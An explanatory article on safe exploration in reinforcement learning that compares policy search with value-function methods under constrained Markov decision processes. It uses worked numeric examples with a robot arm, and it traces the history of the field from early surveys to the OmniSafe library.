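# Policy search and safe exploration in reinforcement learning, compared with value-function methods

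## Learning by trial under a safety limit

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher. Because nobody shows it the right action, it has to learn by trying, and some of what it tries will turn out badly. Such mistakes hardly matter in a video game, but they can injure someone when the agent controls a physical machine. Safe exploration is the problem of learning by trial and error without doing unacceptable harm.

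Most methods belong to one of two families. Value-based methods estimate the reward that will follow each action in each situation, then take the action with the highest estimate. Policy search directly adjusts the parameters of the rule that chooses actions. Much recent work on safe exploration uses policy search, partly because it works well with the continuous motor commands of robots.

### A robot arm beside people

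Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, motivate safe exploration with an industrial arm that learns to assemble a new product in a factory. A bad movement could damage the arm, the plant, or somebody working nearby. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook, describe a similar arm that picks up objects and places them, with enough detail to fill in the formal terms:

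- The **state** s is what the agent has to go on at a given moment: the latest joint angles and velocities and, for an arm beside people, where the people are.
- The **action** a is the set of voltages applied to the joint motors.
- The **reward** r is +1 for each object placed, with a small negative amount at each step for jerky motion.

Each action puts the arm in a new state. If the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, the problem is a Markov decision process. Sutton and Barto point out that this is a restriction on the state, which has to include everything about the past that affects the future. An arm with no sensor for people doesn't meet this requirement, because its state omits whether someone is nearby, the information that matters most for safety. The agent does not know the transition probabilities at the start, so it has to experiment.

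The agent's goal is a high **return**, the sum of rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ is the **discount factor**, a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 received fifteen steps in the future counts as 0.86. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts.

A **policy** π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. A **value function** is the expected return under a given policy, starting from a state, V(s), or from a state and a first action, Q(s,a). The same state can therefore have different values under different policies.

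### One learning step of each kind

To keep the arithmetic small, suppose that the arm is holding a part and can move it either fast or slowly.

Q-learning is the best-known value-based method. It stores an estimate Q(s,a) for every state and action, in a table or a neural network. Most of the time the arm follows the greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest estimate. With a small probability ε it takes a random action, because otherwise it would never discover that its estimates are wrong. After each step, the method corrects one estimate:

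Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

The bracket holds the gap between the old estimate and a better-informed target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state s′. The step size η sets how much of that gap to close. Suppose Q is 0.52 for slow and 0.50 for fast, and a random draw makes the arm move fast. No reward arrives yet, but the best action in the next state has an estimate of 0.80. With γ = 0.9 and η = 0.1, the target is 0.72, the gap is 0.22, and the estimate for fast rises by only 0.022, to 0.522. But fast now ranks above slow, so at ε = 0.1 the probability that the arm moves fast in this state rises from 5% to 95%.

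A policy-gradient method stores no such estimates. It stores the parameters θ of the policy, and here a single parameter will do, with the probability of moving fast equal to 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Write J(θ) for the expected return of the policy with parameters θ. The method climbs J(θ) by small steps. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives the direction of the step for REINFORCE, the classic algorithm of this kind; with a step size α it reads

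θ ← θ + α G ∇ log π(a|s;θ)

The gradient points in the direction that makes the action just taken more probable. The size of the return G scales the step, and its sign determines whether the step follows the gradient or goes the opposite way. At θ = 0, the arm is equally likely to move fast or slow. If it moves fast and the return is 0.8, a gradient of 0.5 and α = 0.5 move θ to 0.2, which raises the probability of moving fast from 50% to 55%. With a return of −0.8, the probability would fall to 45%. A later section compares how a safety limit affects a ranking that can flip and a probability that changes gradually.

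*A Review of Causal Decision Making* (2025) also counts gradient-free methods as policy search. These methods look for the best policy within a predefined class. In all policy search methods, learning changes θ, which determines the behaviour.

Raw returns are noisy, since G depends on everything that happened after the action, including luck. **Actor-critic** methods reduce this noise by training a value function (the critic) alongside the policy (the actor) and using the critic's estimates as a baseline. If the critic estimates the value of the current state at 0.7, a return of 0.8 is only 0.1 above the baseline, and the update above moves θ to 0.025 instead of 0.2. The **advantage**, Q(s,a) − V(s), is how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state.

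*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) treats actor-critic methods as a third class, while the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists them under policy-based methods. The second classification is more useful here because the actor picks the action. It also avoids the impression that policy search does without value functions, since most modern policy search learns them. For example, the algorithm that Achiam and colleagues call policy search relies on advantages for both reward and cost. Policy search therefore differs from value-function methods in that the action comes from a parameterised policy rather than from maximising a learned value.

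### Whose data the method learns from

The Q-learning update uses the highest estimated value among the next actions, whatever the arm actually does next. It can therefore learn from data collected by any policy, including an earlier one, or by a human operator. Methods like this are **off-policy**. The REINFORCE update needs returns from the current policy, because returns from another policy are evidence about that other policy. This makes REINFORCE **on-policy**, so the arm has to collect new data after each update.

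Both value-based methods and policy search can learn on-policy or off-policy, and the overview *Reinforcement Learning* gives examples of all four combinations. For instance, Sarsa is a value-based method that learns on-policy, while soft actor-critic trains a parameterised policy off-policy.

An off-policy method can make training safer by reusing old records. In the extreme case, offline reinforcement learning, the arm does not move during training at all. But an off-policy method involves two policies, the one it is learning about and the one that moves the arm. At ε = 0.1, the greedy policy may be gentle while the arm still makes a random movement one step in ten. A safety limit therefore protects people nearby only if it applies to the policy that moves the arm.

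### Constrained decision problems

Subtracting a penalty from the reward discourages harm, but a policy can still gain by causing harm if doing so earns enough extra reward. If touching a person subtracts 10 and placing a part adds 1, a style of movement that places eleven more parts per contact scores higher. Raising the penalty increases the number of extra parts needed to offset a contact, but does not remove the trade-off.

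Achiam and colleagues argue that it is often more convenient to state the task as a reward and the safety requirement as a constraint. The standard formalism is the **constrained Markov decision process** (CMDP). It adds to the ordinary problem a cost function, which might be 1 at every step where the arm touches a person and 0 otherwise, and a cost limit d. Define J_C(θ) as the expected discounted sum of costs, just as J(θ) is the expected discounted sum of rewards. The problem is then

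maximise J(θ) subject to J_C(θ) ≤ d

A policy that meets the limit is **feasible**. There can be several costs, each with its own limit. No amount of reward compensates for exceeding d, but costs up to d carry no penalty. A policy with no contacts and a policy exactly at the limit are therefore equally acceptable, and the one that earns more reward is preferred. Where fast movement brings both more parts and more contacts, learning will push the policy up to the limit. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025) report in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that policy optimisation is often unstable near this limit.

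For a small problem with known transition probabilities, linear programming finds the best feasible policy without any trials. A learning agent instead has to estimate J_C(θ) from experience, and it can only get experience of contacts by making them.

### When the limit has to hold

"Safe reinforcement learning" can mean any of three demands, and a method that meets one of them may fail the others badly.

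**A safe final policy.** Only the final policy must satisfy the constraints; violations during training do not count. Achiam and colleagues note that primal-dual methods, which learn during training how heavily to penalize constraint violations, can converge to policies that satisfy the constraints. A robot arm could exceed the limit throughout its first ten thousand episodes and still meet this standard, which is acceptable if those episodes took place in a simulator.

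The policy must be feasible before training begins and after every update. An on-policy method gathers its data with the current policy, so the expected cost of every training episode then stays within the limit d.

The arm must never take an unsafe step, during training or afterwards. A sequence of feasible policies does not guarantee this, for reasons explained below.

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tabulate which algorithms have a proven safety guarantee during training and which have one only after convergence. Of the online algorithms they list for limits on expected cumulative cost, only one has a guarantee that covers training, while nearly all of those for constraints at every step have one. The table lists no safety guarantee of either kind for the algorithm of Achiam and colleagues, although they claim that it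 nearly satisfies the constraints at each iteration. Much of this disagreement presumably arises because they claim only near-satisfaction.

An agent can avoid every unsafe step only if it knows something before it starts, since otherwise its first action could be unsafe. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, by Moldovan and Abbeel, compares two agents exploring a grid of squares with heights from 1 to 5. They could drop down any cliff but could not climb more than one level at a time, and they could see only the heights around squares they had visited. The first agent sought out unknown squares, jumped into pits and got stuck. The second moved only where the map so far guaranteed a way back, which it could work out because it knew the rules of climbing in advance. It explored the whole region that it could reach and return from. For a real helicopter practising aerobatics, where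 nobody has exact rules, Moldovan and Abbeel accept a low probability of crashing.

### What the limit is a limit on

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates expected, probabilistic and state-wise safety quantities. Wachi and colleagues go further and distinguish seven formulations, but the main division is this:

| Kind of limit | Requirement | For the arm |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | The average total cost of an episode is at most d | At most d contacts per episode, on average |
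| Probability of failure | The chance of any unsafe state during an episode is at most p | At most a fraction p of episodes include a contact |
| State-wise constraint | The cost at each step stays below a threshold, with probability 1 | Force on a person never exceeds the threshold |

The CMDP defined above limits the expected cost, so it constrains only the average over episodes. Suppose the limit d is 0.1 contacts per episode, without discounting. A policy that touches somebody once every ten episodes is feasible, and so is one that runs cleanly for ninety-nine episodes and then hits somebody ten times in the hundredth, because both average 0.1. If the cost function assigns 100 to a crushing blow, a policy that delivers one every thousand episodes is feasible too. Over a thousand training episodes, the arm can be expected to touch people up to a hundred times even if the algorithm works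 correctly and every update stays within the limit.

A limit on expected cost also bounds the probability of failure. The chance of at least one unsafe step in an episode can never exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, so d = 0.1 caps the share of episodes with a contact at 10%, and d = 0.01 caps it at 1%. The limit can be stricter than necessary. The policy with ten contacts in one episode out of a hundred fails only 1% of the time, but d = 0.01 rules it out because it averages 0.1 contacts per episode. Wachi and colleagues prove the relation for undiscounted costs, and it can fail when costs are discounted. At γ = 0.99, a contact at step 500 has a weight of less than 0.007, so a policy that is certain to hit somebody at that step, and at no other time, would satisfy a discounted limit of 0.01.

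Limits on the probability of failure usually apply per episode, so the chance of at least one failure grows with the number of episodes. If each episode independently has a 1% chance of a contact, the chance of at least one contact in a hundred episodes is 63%.

State-wise constraints do no averaging. A limit on the *expected* cost at each step looks state-wise but still averages over runs, so it can allow a rare heavy blow at step 40 if contact at that step is gentle in most runs. Wachi and colleagues show how to turn a budget for a whole episode into a constraint on each step by tracking the remaining budget and requiring that no step cost more than what is left. For example, an arm that has used two units of a three-unit budget for contact force may use at most one more. Wachi and colleagues also note that this strictness usually lowers the reward.

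The expected-cost limit is equivalent to an outright ban when costs are never negative and d is 0, because the probability of any cost must then be 0. No finite number of cost-free episodes can establish that a policy meets this limit. A policy that leads to contact with a person once in ten thousand episodes, on average, has about a 90% chance of completing a thousand test episodes without any contact.

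## How safe-exploration research came to centre on policy search

Policy search became the usual approach to safe exploration only around 2017. Until then, most researchers who wanted an agent to learn without accidents used value functions, and a widely cited survey described policy search as a poor place to add safety.

### Two rows out of thirty

García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, classified most of the methods they reviewed in a table of thirty rows. One column gives the kind of learner:

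| Kind of learner | Rows |
|---|---|
| Model free: learns by backing up experienced rewards, as Q-learning does | 21 |
| Model based: first estimates how the environment behaves | 6 |
| Policy search | 2 |
| Relational: describes states and actions in a logical language | 1 |

These labels are coarse. The model-free rows include Castro and colleagues (2012), who used a policy gradient to limit the variance of the return, so at least three rows are policy search under the definition given earlier. Policy search would still be a minority after a few more corrections of this sort. It would also be a minority without the ten methods that change what the agent maximises, most of which aim only at a safe final policy. The other twenty methods change how the agent explores, and the table labels two of them policy search.

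Both of those methods evolve neural networks. They keep a population of networks, each a complete policy, and build the next generation from the ones that score best. Martín H. and Lope won the helicopter-control task of a 2009 reinforcement learning competition this way. Their initial population included networks that copied error-free teacher policies, which sped up learning and probably prevented some crashes. The competition scored only performance after learning, so the win is indirect evidence about safety during learning.

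García and Fernández accepted that policy search had done well at avoiding risky situations, but they attributed this to the teachers. They argued that the difficulty of extracting knowledge from a network's weights "makes it almost impossible to incorporate mechanisms for safe exploration" during learning.

The mechanisms they favoured detect a risky situation as it arises and hand control to a teacher. Clouse (1997), for instance, had the agent ask for advice when its Q-values for the available actions were close together. Under this rule, the robot arm with estimates of 0.52 for slow and 0.50 for fast might stop and ask. Torrey and Taylor (2012) counted how many times the agent had substantially updated a Q-value in the current state. Other researchers measured how far the current state was from states the agent already knew. A network that only outputs an action provides none of these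 signals.

This objection applies only to what the networks output, since the weights of a Q-network are as hard to read as those of a policy network. A Q-network outputs an estimate of each action's value, which a safety mechanism can check. Policy search lacked a number that measured risk, but there are other ways to get one, such as running the policy and adding up the costs.

García and Fernández also discussed constraints, which they considered a natural solution to safe exploration. But they warned that many constrained problems are computationally intractable, which makes it hard to design algorithms for large tasks. The formulation that later became standard was therefore already known in 2015, but researchers lacked a practical way to apply it to neural networks.

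### The argument from robotics

Roboticists had already argued the opposite. In *A Survey on Policy Search for Robotics*, Deisenroth, Neumann and Peters (2013) argued that value-function methods are hard to use on real robots because these methods require data from the whole space of states and actions. An arm with seven joints has seven angles, seven velocities and seven motor commands. Dividing the range of each of these 21 numbers into just ten intervals gives 10²¹ combinations, far more than any robot could try.

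A neural network can fill the gaps by generalising, but errors can then spread, because value-based methods use some estimates to correct others. Value functions can also have sudden jumps that are hard to approximate. Deisenroth and colleagues give the example of a pendulum whose motor is too weak to lift it directly. At some combinations of angle and speed, the motor can only just push the pendulum upright, but with slightly less speed the pendulum has to swing back first to gather momentum. The value drops abruptly at that boundary. If the learned function smooths over the drop, the greedy policy will choose bad actions near it.

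Continuous motor commands are also difficult for value-function methods. A greedy policy has to find the highest-valued action at every step, which is easy with two actions but requires solving an optimisation problem when the action is seven continuous voltages. A parameterised policy avoids this search because it outputs the voltages directly.

The argument most relevant to safety is about where the robot explores. In *Policy Search*, a 2015 machine-learning conference tutorial, Peters and Neumann argued that a robot using value-based learning explores the whole state space with independent random actions at each step, which might damage it. In policy search, they said, the robot tries variations on its current behaviour, and the policy changes a little at a time. A later section describes how adding exploration noise to the policy's parameters instead of its actions makes these variations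 smoother.

Local exploration is useful only if the current behaviour is already tolerable. Policy search helps here too, because an engineer can build prior knowledge into the form of the policy and set its initial parameters from an expert's demonstration. Peters and Neumann describe a robot that learned to hit a ball off a stand. It imitated a demonstrated swing and then improved it with an actor-critic method, often performing well after 150 to 300 trials.

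García and Fernández attributed the good record of policy search to starting from a teacher rather than to policy search itself, whereas Deisenroth and colleagues counted the ease of starting from a teacher among its advantages. The second view is more convincing, because an engineer choosing a method cares whether the robot crashes, not which part of the method prevents it. But it doesn't meet the demand for a mechanism that detects danger during learning.

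Peters and Neumann call a policy update safe if it keeps the new policy close to the old one. This definition sets no cost limit. If a demonstrated swing passes a few centimetres from somebody's head, even a small variation on it could be disastrous. Deisenroth and colleagues mention a second way to explore cautiously, which is to explicitly discourage the robot from entering undesired regions. This idea is not specific to policy search.

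Local search also has drawbacks. It finds the best policy near its starting point, so a robot that begins with a mediocre swing may only refine that swing. Learning directly on the robot also takes many trials, which cause wear and usually need some human supervision. Training in a learned model of the robot reduces the number of trials, but the resulting policy may rely on the model's errors. Deisenroth and colleagues report that learned models can contain negative masses or negative friction, and that policy search often produces policies that rely on these impossibilities and work poorly.

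### What changed by 2017

By 2017, policy search had become the leading approach to controlling complicated simulated bodies. Researchers had used it to train neural networks for locomotion and manipulation tasks that involved many joints and continuous commands. Achiam and colleagues cited this success as a reason to build a constrained method on policy search.

A second reason was stability, since a single bad update can ruin a neural-network policy that had been performing well. Trust-region methods, which limit how far the policy can move in one update, usually prevented this. The roboticists had recommended small changes to protect the machine, and researchers in deep reinforcement learning now had a reason to make them even in simulation, where there was no hardware to damage.

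The other half of the development was a constraint on the expected cost, J_C(θ). This cost depends on the policy's behaviour, so researchers can estimate it by running the policy and adding up the costs. If the episode's total cost replaces the return in the REINFORCE formula, the formula also shows which changes to θ would raise the expected cost. The learner can therefore steer away from costly behaviour without anyone knowing what the individual weights do.

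Achiam and colleagues were not the first to combine policy search with safety constraints, and they explain why the earlier attempts fell short:

- Uchibe and Doya (2007) altered the policy gradient when the policy reached a constraint, but could not prevent the policy from becoming unsafe in the first place.
- Bou Ammar and colleagues (2015) assumed that the safety constraints were linear in the policy's parameters. Each update also required solving an expensive optimisation problem, which ruled out large networks.
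- Chow and colleagues (2015) used a primal-dual method to trade off return against risk, which promises only a safe final policy.

The 2017 method, constrained policy optimization, works with neural networks and aims to keep every policy during training below or close to the limit. A later section explains how.

Researchers had found a different definition of safety that suited their existing learning algorithms, but it did not meet García and Fernández's request for an agent that could detect immediate danger from the earliest steps of learning. A constraint on expected cost does not identify unfamiliar states. The theoretical version of constrained policy optimization also needs a feasible policy to start from.

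The definition soon spread through shared software. In 2019 OpenAI published code to accompany a benchmark for safe exploration. According to SourcePulse's *safety-starter-agents* page, the code contained two standard policy-gradient algorithms, PPO (proximal policy optimization) and TRPO (trust region policy optimization), a version of each with a learned penalty on cost, and constrained policy optimization. Researchers who used these baselines were therefore comparing their new methods with policy gradients.

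Achiam (2021), in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the main formalism for safe exploration. He prefers a constraint to a fixed penalty in the reward for two reasons. First, nobody can work out before training which penalty will produce a given level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent behaves unsafely, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Second, even a penalty that leads to a safe final policy doesn't ensure that the agent meets its safety requirements throughout training.

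He also rejects the rule that Moldovan and Abbeel used in their grid of cliffs, that an agent should never enter a state from which it cannot return. It is a reasonable rule of thumb in some robotics problems, but it forbids good irreversible actions, such as a robot arm gluing two parts together.

These are good arguments for constraints but not for policy search in particular, since a value-based method can also estimate cost separately from reward and account for a limit on it. Achiam again cites the strong performance of policy search on high-dimensional control when discussing the choice of algorithm.

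### Counting the algorithms in use now

The clearest evidence of the present balance is a software library. Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *OmniSafe*, introduced a collection of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, partly to replace OpenAI's code, which had gone without updates since its release. The algorithm registry in the documentation for PKU-Alignment's *OmniSafe* contains 32 entries:

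| Group | Algorithms | Source of the agent's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 19 | A parameterised policy, which policy gradients improve |
| Off-policy | 6 | A parameterised policy, which learns from a critic's estimates |
| Model-based | 4 | A learned model of the environment, mostly through planning |
| Offline | 3 | A fixed set of records, with no trials during learning |

The share of algorithms that use policy search depends on how one counts actor-critic methods. Counting them as policy search, as in the previous section, gives 25 of the 32 algorithms, or 78%. Excluding the six off-policy methods, which rely most heavily on their critics, leaves 19, or 59%. If every method with a critic went into a separate category, almost none would be left, because the shared design that Ji and colleagues describe has an actor and two critics, one for reward and one for cost. The registry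 has no online method that, like Q-learning, simply takes the highest-valued action, though two of the offline algorithms are labelled "Q-learning based".

The total of 25 somewhat exaggerates the variety. Ten of the on-policy entries are five safety techniques, each listed once with PPO and once with TRPO. The six off-policy entries apply two of those five techniques to three actor-critic learners. If each technique is counted once across the whole library, policy search accounts for 14 of 20, or 70%. That is still a clear majority, but some of the lead exists because it is easy to add another combination to existing code.

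Other recent work fits the same pattern. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a benchmark built on problems from operations research, tests five on-policy policy-gradient methods and three off-policy actor-critic methods from OmniSafe, but no purely value-based ones. In its table of software, *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) lists only policy-gradient and actor-critic methods for one algorithm library. The titles of *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) and *SGPC* (2026), short for "safety-guiding policy constraint", suggest that constraints on policies also remain an active subject.

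The wider literature appears less concentrated on policy search. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) cites six works as examples of policy-based safe reinforcement learning and eight as examples of value-based. Its overview of ways to find a safe policy cites 14 works on primal-dual and trust-region methods, which make up much of OmniSafe, and 13 on formal methods alone, which check an agent's behaviour against a mathematical specification. These citations are illustrative and not a census, but they suggest that the field has not abandoned other approaches.

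Gu and colleagues also point to substantial research on constrained problems that are small enough to represent in a table or have a simple linear structure. They describe deep learning for large, continuous constrained problems as relatively new. Policy search dominates mainly in that newer area.

### Safety or popularity?

Safe-exploration research probably moved to policy search mostly because policy gradients were successful in general. Safety concerns better explain which policy-gradient methods researchers chose than why they chose policy gradients at all.

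The tasks researchers study have changed since 2015. Of the 30 methods in García and Fernández's 2015 table, 21 had been applied to problems with a small set of discrete actions, which suit Q-learning. The environments that PKU-Alignment lists for OmniSafe are simulated vehicles, walking bodies and robot hands, all with continuous actions. Policy gradients would be a natural choice for these tasks even without safety concerns. Researchers also needed policy gradients that could train large networks reliably. The change in tasks doesn't fully explain the shift to policy search, since only two of the nine methods in the 2015 table that had been applied to large or continuous action sets carry the policy-search label.

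Safety has some influence on which tasks researchers choose. Robots can hurt people and need continuous commands, so researchers concerned with physical harm have reason to favour methods that handle such commands. This reason is weaker for scheduling and planning problems in operations research, yet the *SafeOR-Gym* experiments used the same algorithms, apparently because OmniSafe made them readily available.

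Roboticists had complained that errors in a value function end up in the policy. This also happens in the six off-policy algorithms, because the policy learns by moving towards actions to which the critic assigns high values. These algorithms keep the advantage of handling continuous actions, but lose much of the protection that avoiding a global value function was supposed to provide. Their use is the clearest sign that this protection is not the main reason for using policy search.

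The robotics argument also depended on a short period of learning from a good starting point. The robot with the ball needed a few hundred trials after a demonstration. An example command in PKU-Alignment's documentation trains PPO with a learned penalty for ten million steps. At twenty steps per second, a physical arm would have to move continuously for almost six days. Simulation makes such training practical, but it removes the danger that led roboticists to recommend local exploration.

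Counting the algorithms in a general-purpose reinforcement learning library would help separate the two explanations. If policy search had a similar share there, the 78% in OmniSafe would be little evidence that researchers prefer it for safety. A much lower share, on similar tasks, would suggest that safety influences their choice more than their stated reasons imply.

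## Where a safety limit acts on a policy and on a value function

The popularity of policy gradients may explain most of the shift, but policy search and value-function methods also handle a safety limit differently. A limit on expected cost applies to a whole policy. In policy search, it restricts the learner to parameters θ whose expected cost J_C(θ) is at most d. Wachi and colleagues write the constraint in all seven of their formulations as a function of the policy that must not exceed zero.

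A value-based method chooses an action in each state by comparing value estimates, so a safety limit has to be either a test on the actions in that state or a penalty in the reward.

### One state and two actions

Suppose the robot arm makes a single decision. Moving fast has reward 1 and cost 1, moving slowly has reward 0 and cost 0, and the cost limit is d = 0.25. If p is the probability of moving fast, the expected reward and the expected cost both equal p. The best feasible policy therefore moves fast with probability 0.25.

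Policy search can use the one-parameter policy from earlier, p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), for which the limit becomes θ ≤ −1.10. A learner that starts at θ = −3, where the arm moves fast about 5% of the time, can raise θ to −1.10 and stop there, at the best policy.

A value-based method with a penalty λ learns the value of reward minus λ times cost, which is 1 − λ for fast and 0 for slow. If λ is below 1, the greedy policy always moves fast and incurs four times the permitted cost. If λ is above 1, it always moves slowly and gets no reward. At λ = 1 the actions tie, and the two values don't show that the arm should choose fast a quarter of the time. Testing each action's expected cost against the limit of 0.25 doesn't solve this, because fast has an expected cost of 1 and is removed, so the arm always moves slowly.

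Random exploration doesn't fix this. If slow is the greedy action and ε = 0.5, the arm moves fast 25% of the time, but the same ε also makes half of its actions random in every other state.

The policy-gradient learner finds 25% because its parameterised policy can express that probability and the limit applies directly to θ. The parameterised policy is not enough by itself, because if a fixed penalty replaces the limit, the learner maximises (1 − λ)p, and p drifts towards 0 or 1, as it does for the greedy policy, but more slowly.

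When an episode has more than one decision, a limit on the whole policy also lets the learner take more risk in one state and less in another. Suppose an episode has two moves, A and then B, and a limit of 0.5 on its average total cost. Moving fast costs 1 at either move, but earns 2 at A and only 1 at B. The best policy moves fast at A half the time and never at B, and earns 1.0 on average. If a test instead limits each move to an average cost of 0.25, the best policy earns only 0.75. Policy search can lower the probability of moving fast at B and raise it at A while keeping the total within the limit. A penalty of λ per unit of cost, with λ between 1 and 2, also rules out moving fast at B and allows it at A, but the greedy policy then moves fast at A every time, at twice the permitted cost.

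### Why the best policy can be random

An ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy, so acting greedily on the optimal values loses no reward. Constrained problems often have stochastic solutions, as Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) point out in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, citing Altman's 1999 book on constrained Markov decision processes. For value-based learning, Yu, Bae and Lee (2026) note in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* that the best feasible policy need not be greedy with respect to its own reward values, because the greedy policy may violate the constraint.

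Altman's linear program shows where the randomness comes from. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set it out in an appendix. Its unknowns are numbers ρ(s,a), the expected number of times that the agent is in state s and takes action a. The program maximises total reward subject to two kinds of condition. One balance equation per state ensures that the agent leaves each state as often as it enters, and one inequality keeps the total cost within d. The policy then follows by division:

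π(a|s) = ρ(s,a) / Σ ρ(s,a′), summing over all actions a′

In the one-decision example, ρ(fast) and ρ(slow) add up to 1 and ρ(fast) cannot exceed 0.25, so the solution is 0.25 and 0.75.

With a single cost limit, some optimal policy randomises in at most one state, between two actions. In the two-move example, that state is A. This follows from the linear program. A linear program that has a solution has one at a corner, where the number of non-zero unknowns is at most the number of conditions. Here there is one condition per state plus one for the cost limit. Every state that the agent visits needs at least one non-zero ρ, so at most one state can have a second.

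A greedy method with a penalty can fail in a large problem even when a good deterministic policy exists. Suppose that an episode consists of a hundred decisions identical to the original one, with a total cost limit of 25. Moving fast at the first 25 and slowly at the other 75 is optimal and needs no randomness. The greedy method will not find this policy, because fast and slow tie at the same λ in all hundred decisions. Just below λ = 1 the arm moves fast every time and incurs a cost of 100, and just above it the arm moves slowly every time and the cost is 0.

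Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give a more realistic case. A robot patrols three places. From the centre it must go to one of the two outer places, and from an outer place it can stay or return to the centre. It has to spend at least a third of its time at each outer place and otherwise as much time as possible in the centre. Choosing by a fair coin toss at every step solves the problem, because the robot then spends a third of its time at each place.

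No weighting of the three rewards picks out this policy. If steps at both outer places are worth less than a step in the centre, the best response is to return to the centre as often as possible, which is half the time. If one outer place is worth more than anywhere else, the robot stays there forever. If all three are worth the same, every policy is equally good, including the right one. Correct weights exist, and with them the maximum of the penalised problem equals the best reward that a feasible policy can earn, but the learner can't determine from those weights which policy to follow.

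### Mixing policies or adding a memory

A value-based method can still meet an average limit by combining several greedy policies. In the one-decision example, the arm could follow "always fast" with probability 0.25 and "always slow" otherwise. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues describe a general version that averages all the policies the learner passes through as λ rises and falls. Averaging the weights of the policies' networks would not give the same result, so every network would have to be stored, which is usually impractical.

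The learner also has to know how much of the quantity restricted by the safety limit each policy accumulates. *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (2019) evaluates policies using existing data collected under other policies, and gives guarantees for both the objective and the constraints.

The alternative is to enlarge the agent's state so that it records past costs. The patrolling robot, for example, could repeat a fixed six-step cycle of centre, left, left, centre, right, right. This meets the requirement without a coin flip, but the robot has to remember whether it has already spent a second step at an outer place.

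Calvo-Fullana and colleagues use the multipliers themselves as the memory. They train a policy that takes both the ordinary state and the current λ as input, so that it has a best response ready for every price. Once training is over, λ keeps changing. It rises when the agent falls behind on a requirement and drops when the agent is ahead. In the one-decision example, repeated many times, the rule would be

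λ ← λ + η(cost − 0.25)

With η = 0.5 and ties broken in favor of the fast move, the arm starts at λ = 0 and moves fast three times, which raises λ to 1.125. One slow move then lowers λ to 1, and from then on the arm repeats one fast move and three slow ones. Each action is greedy, but the long-run average cost is exactly 0.25.

In the patrolling task, the probability of staying at an outer place jumped between 0 and 1 in the same way. No single run of ten steps met the requirement exactly, but the average over all the runs did. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that, in general, the long-run averages satisfy the constraints with probability 1, and the reward falls short of the best possible by at most a margin that shrinks as the step size does.

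Coins, mixtures and memories can have the same expected cost and still produce very different episodes. Suppose that an episode has four moves, that each fast move causes one contact, and that the limit is one contact per episode on average:

| How the arm moves fast a quarter of the time | Episodes with any contact | Most contacts in one episode |
|---|---|---|
| It tosses a coin at each move | 68% | 4 |
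| It draws one fixed policy for each episode | 25% | 4 |
| It remembers past contacts | 100% | 1 |

A limit on the probability of failure would favour the mixture, while a limit on the worst episode would favour memory.

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, argue that agents often need to track their accumulated cost even when the limit applies only to the average. In their example, two safe routes through a hazardous area cross. A robot that switches routes at the crossing spends too long in the hazard, so it must know how much of its budget remains to tell which moves are safe there. They add the remaining budget to the state, which also lets them start with a strict budget and relax it gradually. In their experiments, this reduced violations during training.

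Adding memory makes greedy methods workable in theory as well as in small examples. Yu and colleagues add a running total z of constraint violations to the state, then give the agent a bonus for reducing z and a penalty for increasing it. The bonus and penalty are zero while the agent is in surplus, grow with the deficit, and level off at a fixed rate to keep them manageable. Because z is part of the state, the reward function stays the same throughout learning, whereas a changing multiplier would keep altering the values the method is trying to estimate.

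With this change, ordinary value iteration and a greedy policy are enough. For problems small enough to fit in a table, Yu and colleagues prove that both the lost reward and the total violation grow roughly with the square root of the number of steps T, so the average violation per step shrinks towards zero. Steps with a surplus cancel steps with a violation in this total, so the result does little to limit the worst violations during training. Yu and colleagues also assume that the agent knows the reward and constraint functions in advance and has to learn only how the environment moves from state to state.

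The accumulated cost can also be added to the state in methods that use neural networks. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) does this in both DQN, the standard deep version of Q-learning, and soft actor-critic. It reports that the resulting methods beat leading constrained methods on reward, on keeping within the limits, or on both.

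Policy search doesn't automatically avoid the switching problem. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues also trained the patrolling robot with a primal-dual policy gradient, which adjusts θ and the multipliers together. The policy kept switching over 400,000 runs, and one switch came about 8,000 runs after the multiplier had passed the value at which the policy should have switched. The constraints held on average, but stopping training at an arbitrary update could have left a policy that violated them. A policy that can express the right probabilities is therefore of limited use if the limit acts only through the multipliers.

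### How a small error changes the cost

The tie at λ = 1 also makes learning sensitive to small errors in the value estimates. At λ = 0.99, fast is worth 0.01 and slow is worth 0. If the estimate for fast is too low by 0.02, the greedy action changes from fast to slow and the expected cost drops from 1 to 0. At λ = 1.01, an estimate for fast that is too high by 0.02 raises the expected cost from 0 to 1. The error needed to change the greedy action shrinks to zero as λ approaches 1.

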